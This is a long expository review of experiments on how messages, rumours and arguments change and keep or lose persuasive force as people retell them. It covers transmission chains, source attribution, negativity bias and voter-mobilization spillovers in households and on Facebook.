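A retelling can also become more negative while supporting either side. The researchers imagine two groups who hear the same official report on vaccines. Supporters of vaccination might retell it as a dire warning about the disease, and opponents as a scornful dismissal of the threat. Both groups' retellings would become more negative while their beliefs moved apart. This is a conjecture about the pandemic, not an experimental result, but it would apply just as well to a driving charge.

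### Which details survive

When people shorten a message, they can keep some kinds of content better than others. Most experiments on these content biases use stories, and few use arguments.

Alex Mesoudi, Andrew Whiten and Robin Dunbar compared four kinds of text in a transmission chain to test whether people favour social information. *‘A fiction author can do anything, we’re bound by the facts’* (Little and Dunstone, 2025) describes the four texts. The first had no people in it and explained how parts of the physical environment affect each other, such as how global warming leads to forest fires. The second described one person dealing with the environment. The third described an everyday interaction between people, such as asking for directions, and the fourth described an intense or scandalous one.

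People remembered the two texts about interactions between people more accurately than the other two. They remembered a scandalous interaction no better than an ordinary one, and adding a single person to a text about the environment made no difference either. If the researchers had compared only a scandalous story with a scientific one, they could not have told whether gossip, characters or relationships made a text easier to remember. An anecdote about two neighbours sharing a lift to work might therefore survive retelling better than a description of how traffic delays buses, even if the description is the better argument.

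Little and Dunstone also review chain experiments that found an advantage for information relevant to survival, although it was weaker than the advantage for social information. Acerbi cites other chain experiments as evidence for two related biases. Those by Blaine and Boyer suggest that people preserve threatening information better, and those by Eriksson and Coultas suggest the same for disgusting information. Eriksson and Coultas compared how well more and less disgusting versions of otherwise similar urban legends lasted.

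The kind of detail that survives best can change as a story is retold. Yoshihisa Kashima asked people to pass on a story in which a man and a woman did some things that fitted gender stereotypes and others that didn't. The first people in the chains were better at keeping the details that didn't fit the stereotypes, but by the end the details that did fit had survived better. An experiment with a single retelling would therefore have suggested the opposite. The final result fits the prediction that chains drift towards what people already expect.

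In *Social transmission favours the 'morally good' over the 'merely arousing'*, Stubbersfield, Dean and colleagues (2019) tested in linear chains whether people pass on moral content better than other content. They found an advantage for content about morally good behaviour, but not for moral content in general. This is evidence against a simple rule that bad news lasts longest.

### Does it matter who tells the story?

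Researchers usually test these biases one at a time, which makes them hard to compare. In *Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives*, Berl and colleagues tested several at once, along with the prestige of the speaker. A professional author wrote two creation myths of about 850 words, and the researchers broke each into about 270 small statements. Each of 163 British and American participants heard one myth in Received Pronunciation, the accent traditionally associated with England's educated upper classes, and the other in a less prestigious accent. This was a West Country accent for British participants and an inland Southern accent for Americans. After playing a memory game for about five minutes, they retold the story aloud.

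They recalled only 14% of the statements. Berl and colleagues report the effects as odds ratios, where the odds are the chance of recalling a statement divided by the chance of forgetting it. The prestigious accent multiplied the odds by 1.16. Information about survival multiplied them by 1.86, and details that defied ordinary biology by 7.56. Social information and negative emotion came in between. For a statement that people would otherwise recall 14% of the time, the chance of recall would be about

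- 16% with the prestigious accent
- 24% with survival information
- 56% with a biologically impossible detail.

The estimate for survival information is imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval (1.22 to 2.84) begins where the interval for prestige ends. There is therefore stronger evidence that prestige matters less than impossible details than that it matters less than survival information. Prestige had its clearest effects on everyday social information and on statements with none of the special kinds of content, so it may help most when a message is otherwise forgettable.

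Positive emotion, moral content and causal explanations had no significant effect. The result for explanations is discouraging for anyone making an argument, because arguments consist largely of explanations. But creation myths are an unusual way to test explanations, and the listeners had no decision to make.

Knowing only that a sentence is social or negative is a poor way to predict whether people will recall it. All the measured factors together, including content, prestige and the participants' characteristics, accounted for about 11% of the variation in what people recalled. Adding unexplained differences between individual people and individual statements raised this to 52%.

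The researchers also tested a single retelling rather than a chain, and they measured recall. An expert's accent might make listeners more likely to believe a statement but no more likely to remember it.

### Losing and inventing sources

People can also drop the original source of a message. In *It happened to a friend of a friend*, Altay, Claidière and Mercier (2020) studied rumours that seem to come from someone in a position to know. Participants imagined meeting a childhood friend who warned them, for example, that there was a serial killer in town. Depending on the version, the friend had heard this from someone whose father was a police officer on the case, or just from a friend. Participants then typed what they would tell their best friend, who thanked them and asked how they knew.

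In the largest of these experiments, the researchers analysed 694 retellings. Of the people who had received a credible source, such as the police officer, 36.5% left it out, while 3.1% of the others invented one. For example, one participant heard from "a friend of a friend" that some people had caught *E. coli* from supermarket milk, and reported that the friend of a friend had caught it. Sources probably disappear more often outside the experiment, since listeners don't always ask how someone knows.

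If these rates stayed the same at every relay, a credible source present at the start would still be there in 64% of versions after one retelling, 41% after two and 28% after three. In the long run, the share of versions with a credible source would settle at

0.031 / (0.031 + 0.365) ≈ 8%.

Altay and colleagues built a fuller model that also tracks how distant the source seems. In their model, about 80% of rumours end up attributed to just "a friend".

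People who keep a credible source usually describe it as closer to them than it is. If a friend tells you a story from her friend's father, a police officer, an accurate retelling would attribute it to your friend's friend's father, and each further retelling would add another link. Yet 70% of the retellings with a credible source placed it two links away, and 74% of the retellings without a credible source mentioned only one link. A source can therefore seem as close after ten retellings as after one.

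Leaving out links in the chain between the teller and a credible source makes rumours more believable. In an experiment with 501 people, average confidence in a rumour was 4.1 on a seven-point scale when a credible source was two links away, but 3.3 when it was three links away. A rumour from an ordinary friend scored 3.4. The differences were smaller in a repeat with 299 people, and the gap between a credible source two links away and an ordinary friend was no longer significant. Still, if people reported the chain accurately, the rumour would probably sound less plausible with each retelling.

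Credible sources may last longer in communities where people hear the same rumour repeatedly. In the experiments, someone who heard a rumour attributed to a credible friend of a friend had a 45% chance of passing it on with the same kind of attribution. Suppose each person hears the rumour from n others, and keeps the attribution if at least one of them passes it on. If a share p of people currently use it, the share in the next round is

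1 − (1 − 0.45p)^n.

When few people use the attribution, each of them leads about 0.45n others to use it, where n is the number of sources each person has. With two sources, that is 0.9 new users each, so the attribution slowly dies out. With three, it is 1.35, so the attribution spreads until about 64% of people use it. With four, about 86% end up using it. Someone who looked only at a straight chain, where everyone has one source, would conclude that the attribution always disappears.

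The woman might tell her friend that a chatbot recommended the driving charge. If people treat chatbots like the sources in these rumours, the colleague may well hear only that "a friend" supports it. He then wouldn't know that the argument came from an AI, so he couldn't trust it more or less for that reason.

### Does retelling sharpen a message?

In the 1940s, the psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman wrote that rumours undergo "levelling", in which details drop out, and "sharpening", in which the few that remain become more prominent. People now sometimes use "sharpening" to mean either that one part of a message survives better than the rest or that it becomes stronger than it was in the original.

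A retelling may give a listener a gloomier overall impression than the original message would, even if nobody has exaggerated anything. Suppose a message contains ten positive and ten negative statements about nuclear power, and a retelling keeps two of the positive ones and four of the negative ones. The negative share rises from 50% to 67%, even though six negative statements have been dropped and the remaining four are no more negative than before.

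Bebbington, MacLeod and colleagues, in *The sky is falling*, collected evidence on both changes by passing a story along 92 chains of four people. The story contained clearly positive, clearly negative and ambiguous events. According to Cognition and Culture's discussion of the experiment, also titled *The sky is falling*, people passed on the negative events more often than the positive ones, and they interpreted the ambiguous events more and more negatively as the story moved along the chain. The clearly negative events survived better, while the ambiguous events were strengthened, because people added something bad that the original left open. This doesn't show that people also exaggerate events that are already clearly bad.

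The evidence is more mixed for messages about danger. In *Bad News Has Wings* (Jagiello and Hills, 2018), the first person in each of 14 chains read four articles on the benefits and dangers of either nuclear energy or food additives, then wrote a message for the next person. Each chain had eight positions, and the researchers counted the positive and negative statements in every message. The share of negative statements rose along the nuclear chains but did not change significantly for food additives, which people dread less.

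Jagiello and Hills conclude that dreaded risks are more prone to this kind of amplification. However, the difference in trend between the two topics was not significant either, and there were only seven chains on each. The study therefore gives good evidence that messages about nuclear energy became more negative, but not that they did so faster than messages about food additives.

The study's main measure is also a share, so it could rise without any new warnings if existing ones survived better than positive statements. The researchers estimated that at each relay in the nuclear chains, 45% of statements were new, while 37% of the old ones were dropped and 43% were distorted. But these rates combine positive and negative statements, so they don't show how much of the increase came from new warnings.

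Seeing the original articles made people's messages more accurate, but not clearly more balanced. Jagiello and Hills split each chain at the sixth position, giving one person only the previous message and another person that message plus the four original articles. Across both topics, people with the articles distorted 20% of statements, compared with 61% for people without them, and added more new statements. In the nuclear chains, their messages were not significantly less negative, though with seven people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

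The largest retelling study found no general drift towards negativity. In *Emotional Valence of Narratives Is Preserved Across Multiple Retellings*, Breithaupt, Li and Kruschke collected 19,086 retellings from 12,840 people in two studies and found that people closely preserved how positive or negative a story was. In *Narrative Retellings Preserve Happiness and Sadness*, Breithaupt explains that he expected happiness and sadness to anchor retellings because people use them to remember and reconstruct a story, especially its ending. In one study, participants wrote happy or sad short stories, which others then retold.

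Differences in the material may explain much of this conflict. A story with a plainly happy ending leaves much less room for reinterpretation than an ambiguous event does. Melumad, Meyer and Kim used news, where a reteller can comment on events and advise the audience. An argument about public policy probably resembles news more than a short story, but none of these studies compared the two directly.

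The table separates the two meanings of sharpening for the studies that bear on them.

| Study | What survived better than the rest | What became stronger than the original |
|---|---|---|
| Mesoudi, Whiten and Dunbar | Interactions between people | Not tested |
| Bebbington and colleagues | Negative events | Ambiguous events became negative |
| Jagiello and Hills | Negative statements, perhaps | Unclear, because new and surviving statements both affect the share |
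| Melumad, Meyer and Kim | Usually negative details, but positive ones if more surprising | Opinion and negativity, even in positive stories |
| Breithaupt and colleagues | A story's happiness or sadness | No general increase in either |
| Graeber and colleagues | The direction of a forecast | Unreliable forecasts seemed more reliable |
| Altay and colleagues | No clear winner | Distant sources seemed closer |

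How a message changes can also depend on who passes it on. Jagiello and Hills found that people who already knew more about the topic wrote less negative messages, while those who initially saw it as more dangerous wrote more negative ones. The negativity of the message they had just received was an even better predictor, and in the nuclear chains it was the only significant one. An early reteller who emphasises the dangers can therefore affect many later versions, even those written by people who know the subject well.

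## Does a message still persuade after several retellings?

The studies described so far mostly tracked how a message's text changed. Only a few researchers have also tested whether the message still persuaded recipients, and their results seem to conflict. In one experiment, a single retelling removed a news article's average effect on opinion, but in another, arguments were as persuasive in the eighth generation as in the first. Whether a message still persuades depends largely on whether people passed on an argument, a conclusion or their own attitude.

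### Facts without the evaluation

In *Through the Grapevine*, Taylor Carlson (2019) compared news with word of mouth in two linked experiments. In the first, people read a Reuters article about the US economy in the first quarter of 2017, then wrote a message about it for a Republican, a Democrat or an Independent. The messages were much shorter and less precise than the article. Republicans also wrote more positively about the economy than Democrats did, as one might expect early in Donald Trump's presidency.

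In the second experiment, a nationally representative sample read either the Reuters article or one of these messages, chosen at random, and took a quiz. People who read a message learned significantly less. *Learning about politics from others gives you less information* (Carlson, 2019) also reports that people who read the article thought the economy was doing worse, while people who read a message did not change their views.

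After one retelling, the article had no average effect on opinion, so its own influence did not reliably reach the second reader. The retold messages may still have persuaded people, because opposite effects can cancel out in an average. Suppose half the messages were upbeat and raised their readers' rating of the economy by 0.2 standard deviations, while the other half were gloomy and lowered it by 0.2. Every message would have persuaded its reader, but the average rating would not have changed. This could have happened here, since the writers' party affected their tone.

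Some people received a message from someone who supported the same party and knew more about politics than they did. They learned as much as people who read the article, but they judged the economy differently. A retelling can therefore preserve the facts and still lead readers to a different opinion, perhaps because a growth figure does not settle whether the economy is doing well, and the teller's wording suggests an answer.

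Such tellers may be hard to find. Carlson notes that people tend to overestimate how much their peers know, and her work with Jaime Settle suggests that people avoid discussing politics with those who know more than they do. The experiment also left out much of what might make a friend persuasive, since its readers saw a stranger's short message about a fairly dull subject and couldn't ask questions.

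Carlson (2024) makes a broader argument in a later book, also titled *Through the Grapevine*, using experiments, surveys and social media. About a third of Americans learn about politics chiefly from their peers, according to the Social Science Research Council. Carlson argues that information becomes sparser, more biased, less accurate and more mobilizing as it moves from the media to one person and then another. Carlson calls the result "distorted democracy", in which the public is underinformed and polarized but also engaged.

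Some of the supporting evidence is weaker than the experiments. Carlson's dissertation, also called *Through the Grapevine*, used two national surveys to show that people who rely on conversation for political information are more likely to believe political rumours. But people who distrust the news might both talk more and believe more rumours, even if conversation didn't spread them. The claim about mobilization matters for measuring influence, because a retelling that leaves opinions unchanged might still get people to vote or protest, which a survey of attitudes alone would miss.

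### Does a personal story keep its force?

Carlson's participants retold a report about economic statistics, which may be an especially hard kind of message to keep persuasive. Aarøe and Petersen argue that frames which match deep-seated psychological biases survive retelling better and influence opinion more afterwards. They tested this by comparing stories about one person's experience, called episodic frames, with statistics about general trends, called thematic frames.

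The researchers and a professional journalist wrote Danish news articles about a proposal to cut welfare benefits. The version supporting the cut described Jesper Jørgensen, a 31-year-old who had lived on benefits for 11 years and spent most of the day playing war games online. He said he would probably find a job if the benefits were lower. The article also reported that 85,000 recipients would gain less than 1,000 kroner a month by working. The version opposing the cut described Rikke Hansen, a single mother of three with a back injury and anxiety, and reported that 26% of recipients were poor.

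Each reader therefore saw a personal story and a set of statistics that supported the same side. Aarøe and Petersen explain in an appendix that they randomly varied which came first and made all four passages about 100 words long. In a separate test, 50 people rated the passages for coherence and readability. The average scores ranged only from 0.67 to 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, so writing quality is unlikely to explain any difference in the passages' effects.

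The chain consisted of consecutive online surveys of nationally representative samples. After reading the article, people moved to a new screen and wrote an account of what they remembered for a new participant, in as much detail as they could. The three tests examined what people recalled, what they passed on, and how it affected opinion. Software measured the first two by counting words associated with each frame, and human coders checked the method. The main findings held for both the article supporting the cut and the one opposing it.

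The personal story can do better than the statistics in such tests without becoming more persuasive than it was originally. Suppose that the story and the statistics each move opinion by 0.3 standard deviations when people read them in the article. After two retellings, the story moves opinion by 0.2 and the statistics by 0.05. The story now has four times the effect of the statistics, but it has still lost a third of its force. Aarøe and Petersen's argument is about this kind of relative advantage. It gives reason to think that the story should lose less force than the statistics, but not that it gains force with each retelling.

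Aarøe and Petersen chose the two people in the stories partly because earlier research suggested that Danes see young men as especially undeserving of benefits and single mothers as especially deserving. This made the experiment more likely to detect an effect, but it also means that any advantage applies to stories that fit what the audience already believes. A story about a hard-working young man who needed benefits might do much worse.

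### Passing on an attitude

*The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) used conversations instead of written messages. In each of 15 chains, the first participant spent 18 minutes reading six articles about triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent, and then discussed it with a second participant for as long as they liked. The second participant then talked to a third, and so on. The chains had 7 to 12 people, and the researchers analysed the first ten positions.

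The researchers coded the conversations in two ways. To measure content, they tracked 61 pieces of information, such as a particular side effect in mice. To measure what they called the signal, they marked each of the informed speaker's sentences as positive, negative or neutral about triclosan, then calculated the share that were negative, leaving out the neutral ones.

Much of the content was lost or distorted in retelling. In one typical chain, the first conversation contained 30 pieces of information, the second kept 13, and only 3 reached the end, all distorted. The chains also grew less alike, so any attractor these messages had was not a shared set of facts. At the first position, an average of 53% of the information in one chain's message was missing from another chain's, and by the tenth position this had risen to 87%. One chain ended up focusing on Greenpeace protests and another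 on breastfeeding.

The overall attitude changed less, though it drifted towards alarm. Curves that Moussaïd and colleagues fitted to the data imply that the tenth conversation contained about 24% as many negative statements as the first, but only 11% as many positive ones. A message that began with equal numbers of each would therefore end up 69% negative. People who finished the experiment more worried about triclosan also tended to pass on relatively more of the negative statements. The correlation was only 0.25, so differences in their views accounted for about 6% of the variation in how they altered the balance.

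Moussaïd and colleagues also measured the listeners' attitudes before and after the conversations by asking participants to mark a line from "not dangerous at all" to "extremely dangerous". The researchers converted the marks to a scale from 0 to 1 and compared each person's change in rating with the gap between the message and their initial rating. The correlation was 0.55, and the fitted line had a slope of 0.45, as if people moved 45% of the way towards the message.

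This is weaker evidence of persuasion than it appears. Almost no one had heard of triclosan, so the initial rating was about chemicals in food and cosmetics generally, while the final one was about triclosan. The researchers subtracted the initial rating from both the final rating and the message. If all three were unrelated but equally spread out, this subtraction alone would produce a correlation of 0.5 and a slope of 0.5. The actual distortion is probably smaller, because people who worry about chemicals in general are likely to worry about triclosan too. But no group gave both ratings without hearing a message, so it is hard to say how much of the change came from the conversation.

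The fitted line also shows that people whose initial rating exactly matched the message ended up 0.14 lower on average, which suggests that the two ratings weren't directly comparable. The experiment gives good evidence that the balance of a message outlasts its facts, and suggestive evidence that listeners adopt that balance.

Attitudes may not travel far when people pass on only their own judgement. *Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs* (Mercier, Majima and colleagues, 2019) describes a later experiment by Moussaïd and others in which people solved simple visual tasks in chains of six. Each person saw the previous person's answers and could tell how accurate that person had been on similar tasks. Better performers influenced the people after them, but the influence disappeared within three steps because people gave too much weight to their own first impressions.

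A message can lose influence with each retelling because listeners mix the opinion they hear with their own. Suppose each person moves 45% of the way towards the opinion they hear, then passes on only their new opinion. The original opinion makes up 45% of the first listener's view, 20% of the second's and 9% of the third's. The other 91% of the third listener's view comes from what the three listeners thought beforehand.

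### Can small biases grow?

Moussaïd and colleagues used simulations to explore what would happen over more retellings. Each simulated person starts with a rating of how dangerous triclosan is, and hears a message with a certain share of negative statements. Their new rating is

initial rating + s × (negative share − initial rating),

where s is the strength of influence. They then change the message slightly before passing it on. The more dangerous they think triclosan is, the more likely they are to add a negative statement and remove a positive one.

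Suppose everyone's initial rating is 0.8, s is 0.45, and the original message contains ten positive and ten negative statements. The table shows the average path, ignoring random variation.

| Earlier relays | Negative share of the message | Listener's new rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.67 |
| 5 | 59% | 0.71 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.76 |
| 15 | 84% | 0.82 |
| 20 | 100% | 0.89 |

The balanced message reassures the first listener, whose rating drops from 0.8 to 0.67. After about 14 relays, it has no effect because it has become as negative as the listeners already were. After 20, it makes them more worried than if they had heard nothing. A researcher who tested only the first few listeners would get the direction of the long-run effect wrong.

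The same can happen to a message that starts out clearly reassuring. If six of its 20 statements were negative, it would be evenly balanced after about 18 relays and then become increasingly alarming. But if fewer than about 13% of its statements were negative, it would persuade the first listeners so thoroughly that they would make it even more reassuring. For a group whose initial rating was only 0.6, this threshold would be about 38%. In this model, the message eventually shifts toward the group's bias unless it starts out strongly one-sided in the other direction.

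In simulations of groups with no bias, a neutral message could still become extreme by chance. If someone happened to add a warning, the next listener became slightly more worried and slightly more likely to add another. After 50 relays, most messages were strongly positive or strongly negative. Amplification was greatest when everyone in the chain thought alike. When people's initial ratings varied as much as they had in the experiment, the message still became more negative, but their final ratings remained spread out.

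These results depend heavily on how the simulated people change the message. Someone with a rating of 0.6 is more likely to add a warning than remove one, even if the message is already 90% negative. If people instead adjusted the message towards their own opinion, this person would make it milder. The message would then settle at the group's initial rating, as in the chains of Bayesian learners described earlier, and never become more extreme than the group. Under both rules, a balanced message becomes more negative in a worried group, so a chain of ten people may not distinguish them. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that people bend a message towards their own views than that a small bias keeps growing.

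The simulated message also doesn't get shorter on average, while the real conversations did. When fewer statements are left, each addition or omission changes the balance more, so a real message might reach its final form sooner than the simulated one does.

### Passing on an argument

Chains of retelling can preserve an argument much better if listeners can check it for themselves. *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs* (Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, 2017) studied this using reasoning problems with a tempting wrong answer. In one problem, Paul, who is married, looks at Linda, and Linda looks at John, who is unmarried. The question is whether a married person is looking at an unmarried person.

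Most people answer that they can't tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married. The correct answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at John, who is unmarried. If she is unmarried, Paul, who is married, is looking at her.

The researchers first tested 226 students in 12 groups, using this problem and a similar one about prices. In half the groups, students could discuss their answers with their neighbours, while in the others they could only show them. The correct answers spread quickly through discussion, even in a group where only 2 of 14 students had started with the right one. Showing answers without discussing them didn't help. In one discussion group, no student started with the correct answer and none reached it.

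They then ran a written chain with 423 online participants over eight generations. After answering the problem, each person read an argument for the correct answer from someone in the previous generation, could change their mind, and wrote their own argument. The researchers measured how many of the people who started with the tempting answer switched to the correct one, and how many both switched and wrote a complete, correct argument. Neither rate changed significantly across generations.

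People mostly put the argument in their own words. One participant expanded a two-line argument into a full paragraph that explained both possibilities. The researchers also gave some people incomplete arguments, such as a bare statement that Linda's marital status didn't matter. Among people who had started with the tempting answer, only 22% switched after reading an incomplete argument, compared with 50% after reading a complete one. But of the 26 people convinced by an incomplete argument, 18 then wrote a complete one. Someone who understands why the answer is correct can fill in the missing steps, so the next person receives a complete argument.

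This is strong evidence that an argument can keep its force through many retellings. It doesn't show that an argument would survive eight retellings in everyday life, because the researchers chose which arguments to pass on. At each step, they selected complete, correct arguments written by people who had originally got the answer wrong, and discarded the rest. In the follow-up experiment, only 33% of people who started with the tempting answer both accepted a complete argument and wrote one themselves. If the argument had to pass through three such people in a row with no one discarding the failures, it would survive only about 4% of the time:

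0.33 × 0.33 × 0.33 ≈ 0.04.

Claidière and colleagues modelled what this means for a population. In their model, 10% of people find the correct answer on their own. The others hear N arguments from the previous generation, and if at least one of these is correct, they accept it and can pass it on with probability T. If p is the share of people who currently have the correct argument, the share in the next generation is

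0.1 + 0.9 × T × (1 − (1 − p)^N).

If T is 50% and people hear just one argument each, the share with the correct answer settles at about 18%, not much higher than if no one talked. With three arguments each, it settles at about 49%. T has to be about 90% for more than half the population to reach the correct answer after hearing one argument each. Hearing from several people makes a large difference, as with credible sources for rumours.

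### Conclusions without reasons

People can also accept a conclusion because they trust its source, but the conclusion then often fails to persuade the next person they tell. When Claidière and colleagues told people that "yes" was the correct answer to the problem about Linda, without explaining why, 39% of those who had given the tempting answer accepted it. When they were also given an argument, 78% did. The 22 people who accepted the answer on authority alone then had to justify it to someone else. Only seven gave a complete argument, and none mentioned that the experimenters had told them the answer.

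The poor arguments the researchers invented had almost no effect. Of 35 people who started with the tempting answer and read one of these arguments, only one ended up with the correct answer and a correct justification. The researchers also told people that an earlier participant had heard the answer from the experimenters. This persuaded 4 out of 28, and only one of the 28 repeated the appeal to authority. No one changed their mind after learning that 45 out of 50 others had answered "yes".

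The problem was of a familiar kind, so people might have preferred to reason about it, or at least to look as though they had. Mercier and colleagues therefore asked participants in the United States and Japan to judge which of two squiggly lines was longer, a task in which reasons are hard to find. Participants first saw that another person was reliably accurate, that another person was confident only when correct, or that a majority was usually right. In a pilot study, 74% of those who had chosen the wrong line on the last question switched to the expert's answer.

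In the main experiment, most participants again accepted the expert's answer, but only a minority mentioned the expertise that had convinced them when they had to persuade someone else. The expertise was also less convincing second-hand. In a second experiment, participants who read a description of the expert's track record were significantly less likely to defer to the expert than those who had seen it for themselves.

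Something similar may happen to the chatbot's case for the driving charge. One of its reasons might be that some drivers will take the bus if driving costs more. The woman's friend can work out why this is plausible and explain it to her colleague in different words, much as people did with the problem about Linda. But she can't work out the figure from another city. If she accepted it because the woman trusts the chatbot, the colleague has to trust the friend, the woman and the chatbot. Most political arguments mix the two kinds of reason, so we should expect some parts to stay persuasive and others to lose their force almost immediately.

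The puzzle also had a correct answer that everyone could recognise once they understood it. People disagree about a driving charge partly because they value different things, and someone who understands an argument may still reject it. The reasoning experiments are therefore probably close to a best case for political persuasion.

### Losing the facts and keeping the direction

A message can lose most of its facts and still support the same side if its facts all point the same way. Suppose the chatbot gives five reasons for the driving charge, and each has a 60% chance of surviving each retelling, independently of the others. After three retellings, any particular reason is still there only 22% of the time, so the listener hears about one of the five on average. But the chance that at least one reason survives is

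1 − (1 − 0.6³)^5 ≈ 70%.

Fidelity has fallen to 22%, while 70% of listeners still hear something in favour of the charge. That share would be higher if people also remembered the conclusion separately from the reasons. But how much a single remaining reason persuades them depends on whether it is a good one.

This protection disappears if the direction depends on one detail, as it did in the medical abstract about coffee. No other fact could replace the adjustment for smoking, so people could remember a lot about the study and still reverse its conclusion.

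Retelling can also turn a balanced message into an argument for what the people passing it on already thought. Suppose a message contains five reasons for the charge and five against, and passes through a group of people who support the charge. At each retelling, they keep 60% of the reasons in favour but only 40% of those against. The ratio of reasons for to reasons against grows by a factor of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 each time, so after three retellings the message contains 3.4 times as many reasons for the charge as against it.

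Opponents can do the same to a message that favours the charge. If it starts with eight reasons for and two against, and they keep 40% of the reasons for and 60% of those against at each retelling, the ratio of for to against falls from 4 to 2.7, 1.8, 1.2 and then 0.8. By the fourth retelling, the message contains, on average, more reasons against the charge than for it. If they kept 48% of the reasons for and 52% of those against, the reversal would take 18 retellings, and by then people would probably have forgotten the message altogether.

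Whether a message keeps favouring the same side or shifts toward its tellers' views depends on how one-sided it was at first, how selectively people retell it, and how many like-minded people in a row pass it on. In a mixed group, a supporter may drop the objections, and an opponent who hears the message next may drop the reasons in favour. These omissions partly cancel out, leaving a shorter message that could favour either side.

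## Do persuasive effects reach friends and households in real life?

Outside a transmission chain, people choose whether to pass a message on and whom to tell. The woman might never mention the driving charge to her friend, or might mention it only to people who already agree with her. Field experiments leave these choices to the participants, and several have found that a message to one person also changes what the people around that person do. But the best-known of these experiments measured whether people voted rather than what they thought.

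### Discussing the news in a laboratory

In *No Need to Watch*, Druckman, Levendusky and McLain (2017) studied opinions, using a design partway between a transmission chain and real life. People who had not watched partisan news discussed it with people who had. These discussions could pass on the programmes' messages and even amplify them. This is a small-scale version of the two-step flow, with the viewers as the opinion leaders.

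Discussion can amplify a programme's effect, even though retelling lost content in many experiments, because people can ask questions and hear the same case from several others. Suppose that watching a programme moves a viewer's opinion by 0.2 standard deviations, and that each viewer in a discussion moves a non-viewer by 0.1. If these effects add up, a non-viewer who talks to three viewers moves by 0.3, which is more than someone who only watched.

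Druckman and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't clear how much viewers influence non-viewers outside the laboratory. The size of this indirect effect depends heavily on how often viewers discuss what they watched. If every viewer discussed a programme with two non-viewers, and discussion was as persuasive as watching, the total indirect effect would be twice the direct effect. If only one viewer in ten did so, it would be a fifth of the direct effect.

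### Why similarity isn't evidence of influence

Surveys usually find that friends and couples think alike, but this doesn't show that they influence each other. People choose friends and partners who resemble them, and then live in the same places and hear the same news, so they would be similar even without any influence.

For example, suppose that partners don't influence each other's voting. In half of all couples, each partner has an 80% chance of voting, and in the other half, each has a 40% chance. A survey would still find that 67% of people whose partner voted also voted, compared with 50% of people whose partner didn't. A researcher could easily mistake this gap of 17 percentage points for influence.

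Random assignment solves the problem. If a researcher tosses a coin to decide which couples to contact, and then contacts one partner in each, the contacted and uncontacted groups will contain similar shares of keen and reluctant couples. In this example, 60% of the uncontacted partners in each group would vote if the message didn't reach them. If more of them voted in the contacted couples, the message must have reached them, either through their partner or by another route.

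Randomly assigning individuals can still give misleading results if people in the control group know people in the treatment group. Suppose a message raises support for the driving charge by 4 percentage points among people who receive it, and by 1 point among their friends in the control group. Comparing the two groups would give an effect of 3 points, which underestimates the direct effect and misses the indirect one. To avoid this, researchers can assign whole households or towns to receive no message, so that the comparison group has little contact with anyone who received it.

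### One person answers the door

In *Is Voting Contagious?*, Nickerson (2008) ran two experiments on households with two registered voters. At some households, canvassers encouraged the person who answered the door to vote, and at others they promoted recycling. Nickerson then compared turnout between the two groups among residents who had not come to the door.

The recycling pitch was a placebo, which let Nickerson compare the two groups using only households where someone answered the door. People who answer may differ from people who don't. They may be at home more, for instance, and live with different kinds of people. If he had compared them with households that nobody visited, these differences could have looked like an effect of canvassing. Comparing all the households that canvassers tried to visit with all those they didn't would have avoided this problem but diluted the effect.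 If someone answered at only 30% of addresses, a 10-point effect would have shrunk to 3 points.

In both experiments, 60% of the increase in the tendency to vote passed to the other resident. The calculation is

share passed on = increase among the other residents / increase among those who answered.

If canvassing raised turnout by 10 points among people who answered the door, it would raise turnout by 6 points among the people they lived with. For every 100 votes gained directly, the campaign would gain another 60.

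In *How Voter Mobilization from Short Text Messages Travels within Households and Families*, Bhatti, Dahlgaard and colleagues (2017) point out that the second resident might have overheard the canvasser, so some of those 60 votes may not have come from one resident influencing another. If 30% of second residents overheard, and the message affected them as much as it affected the person at the door, overhearing would account for half of the indirect effect.

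Bhatti and colleagues sent text messages to young Danes before the 2013 local elections and the 2014 European Parliament elections, because other people in a household are unlikely to see someone's texts. Official voter lists showed who had voted, and population registers showed who lived together and who their parents were. The researchers estimated that about 30% of the direct effect reached other people in the household, including parents. But the direct effects were small, and the researchers could not be certain that any of the effect had spread. They calculated that their results should still come close to convincing an initial sceptic that it had.

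They found no evidence of an effect on parents who lived elsewhere, which suggests that living together matters more than being related. They also describe an earlier experiment in which Sinclair and others mailed people letters that put social pressure on them to vote. The effect within households was slightly more than half as large as in Nickerson's experiments, and there was no evidence of an effect on neighbours.

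### Sixty-one million Facebook users

The largest experiment took place on 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections. In *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned every adult American who opened Facebook that day to one of three groups. About 60 million saw a message encouraging them to vote, with a link to find their polling place, an "I Voted" button, and pictures of up to six friends who had already clicked it. About 611,000 saw the same message without the pictures, and about 613,000 saw nothing.

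To check who had really voted, the researchers matched 6.3 million users to public voting records. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw the message with pictures than among those who saw no message. The message without pictures had an estimated effect of zero, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out an effect of 0.39 points.

They then compared the friends of people who saw the message with the friends of people in the control group. Two people counted as close friends if they interacted more than about 80% of pairs did. On average, users had about 10 close friends and 139 other friends. The table gives the results in percentage points.

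| Action | Direct effect of the message with pictures | Indirect effect per close friend who saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Clicking "I Voted" | 2.08 | 0.099 |
| Looking up a polling place | 0.26 | 0.012 |
| Voting, according to public records | 0.39 | 0.224 |

The direct effects on the two online actions are measured against the message without pictures, because the control group had nothing to click. Ordinary friends had a small effect on clicking "I Voted", but there was no evidence that they affected the other two actions.

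People have several close friends, so the indirect effects add up. Bond and colleagues estimate that the message produced about 60,000 votes directly and another 280,000 through close friends, together about 0.14% of the voting-age population. *A 120 Million Person Follow-Up to a 61 Million Person Experiment* (2015), a conference talk that added a second experiment from 2012, also concludes that strong ties play an important part in getting people to vote.

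The effect may also reach friends of friends. The researchers estimate that close friends led people to click "I Voted" about 559,000 more times, and that close friends of close friends added another million clicks. The effect on each friend of a friend is smaller, but there are many more of them.

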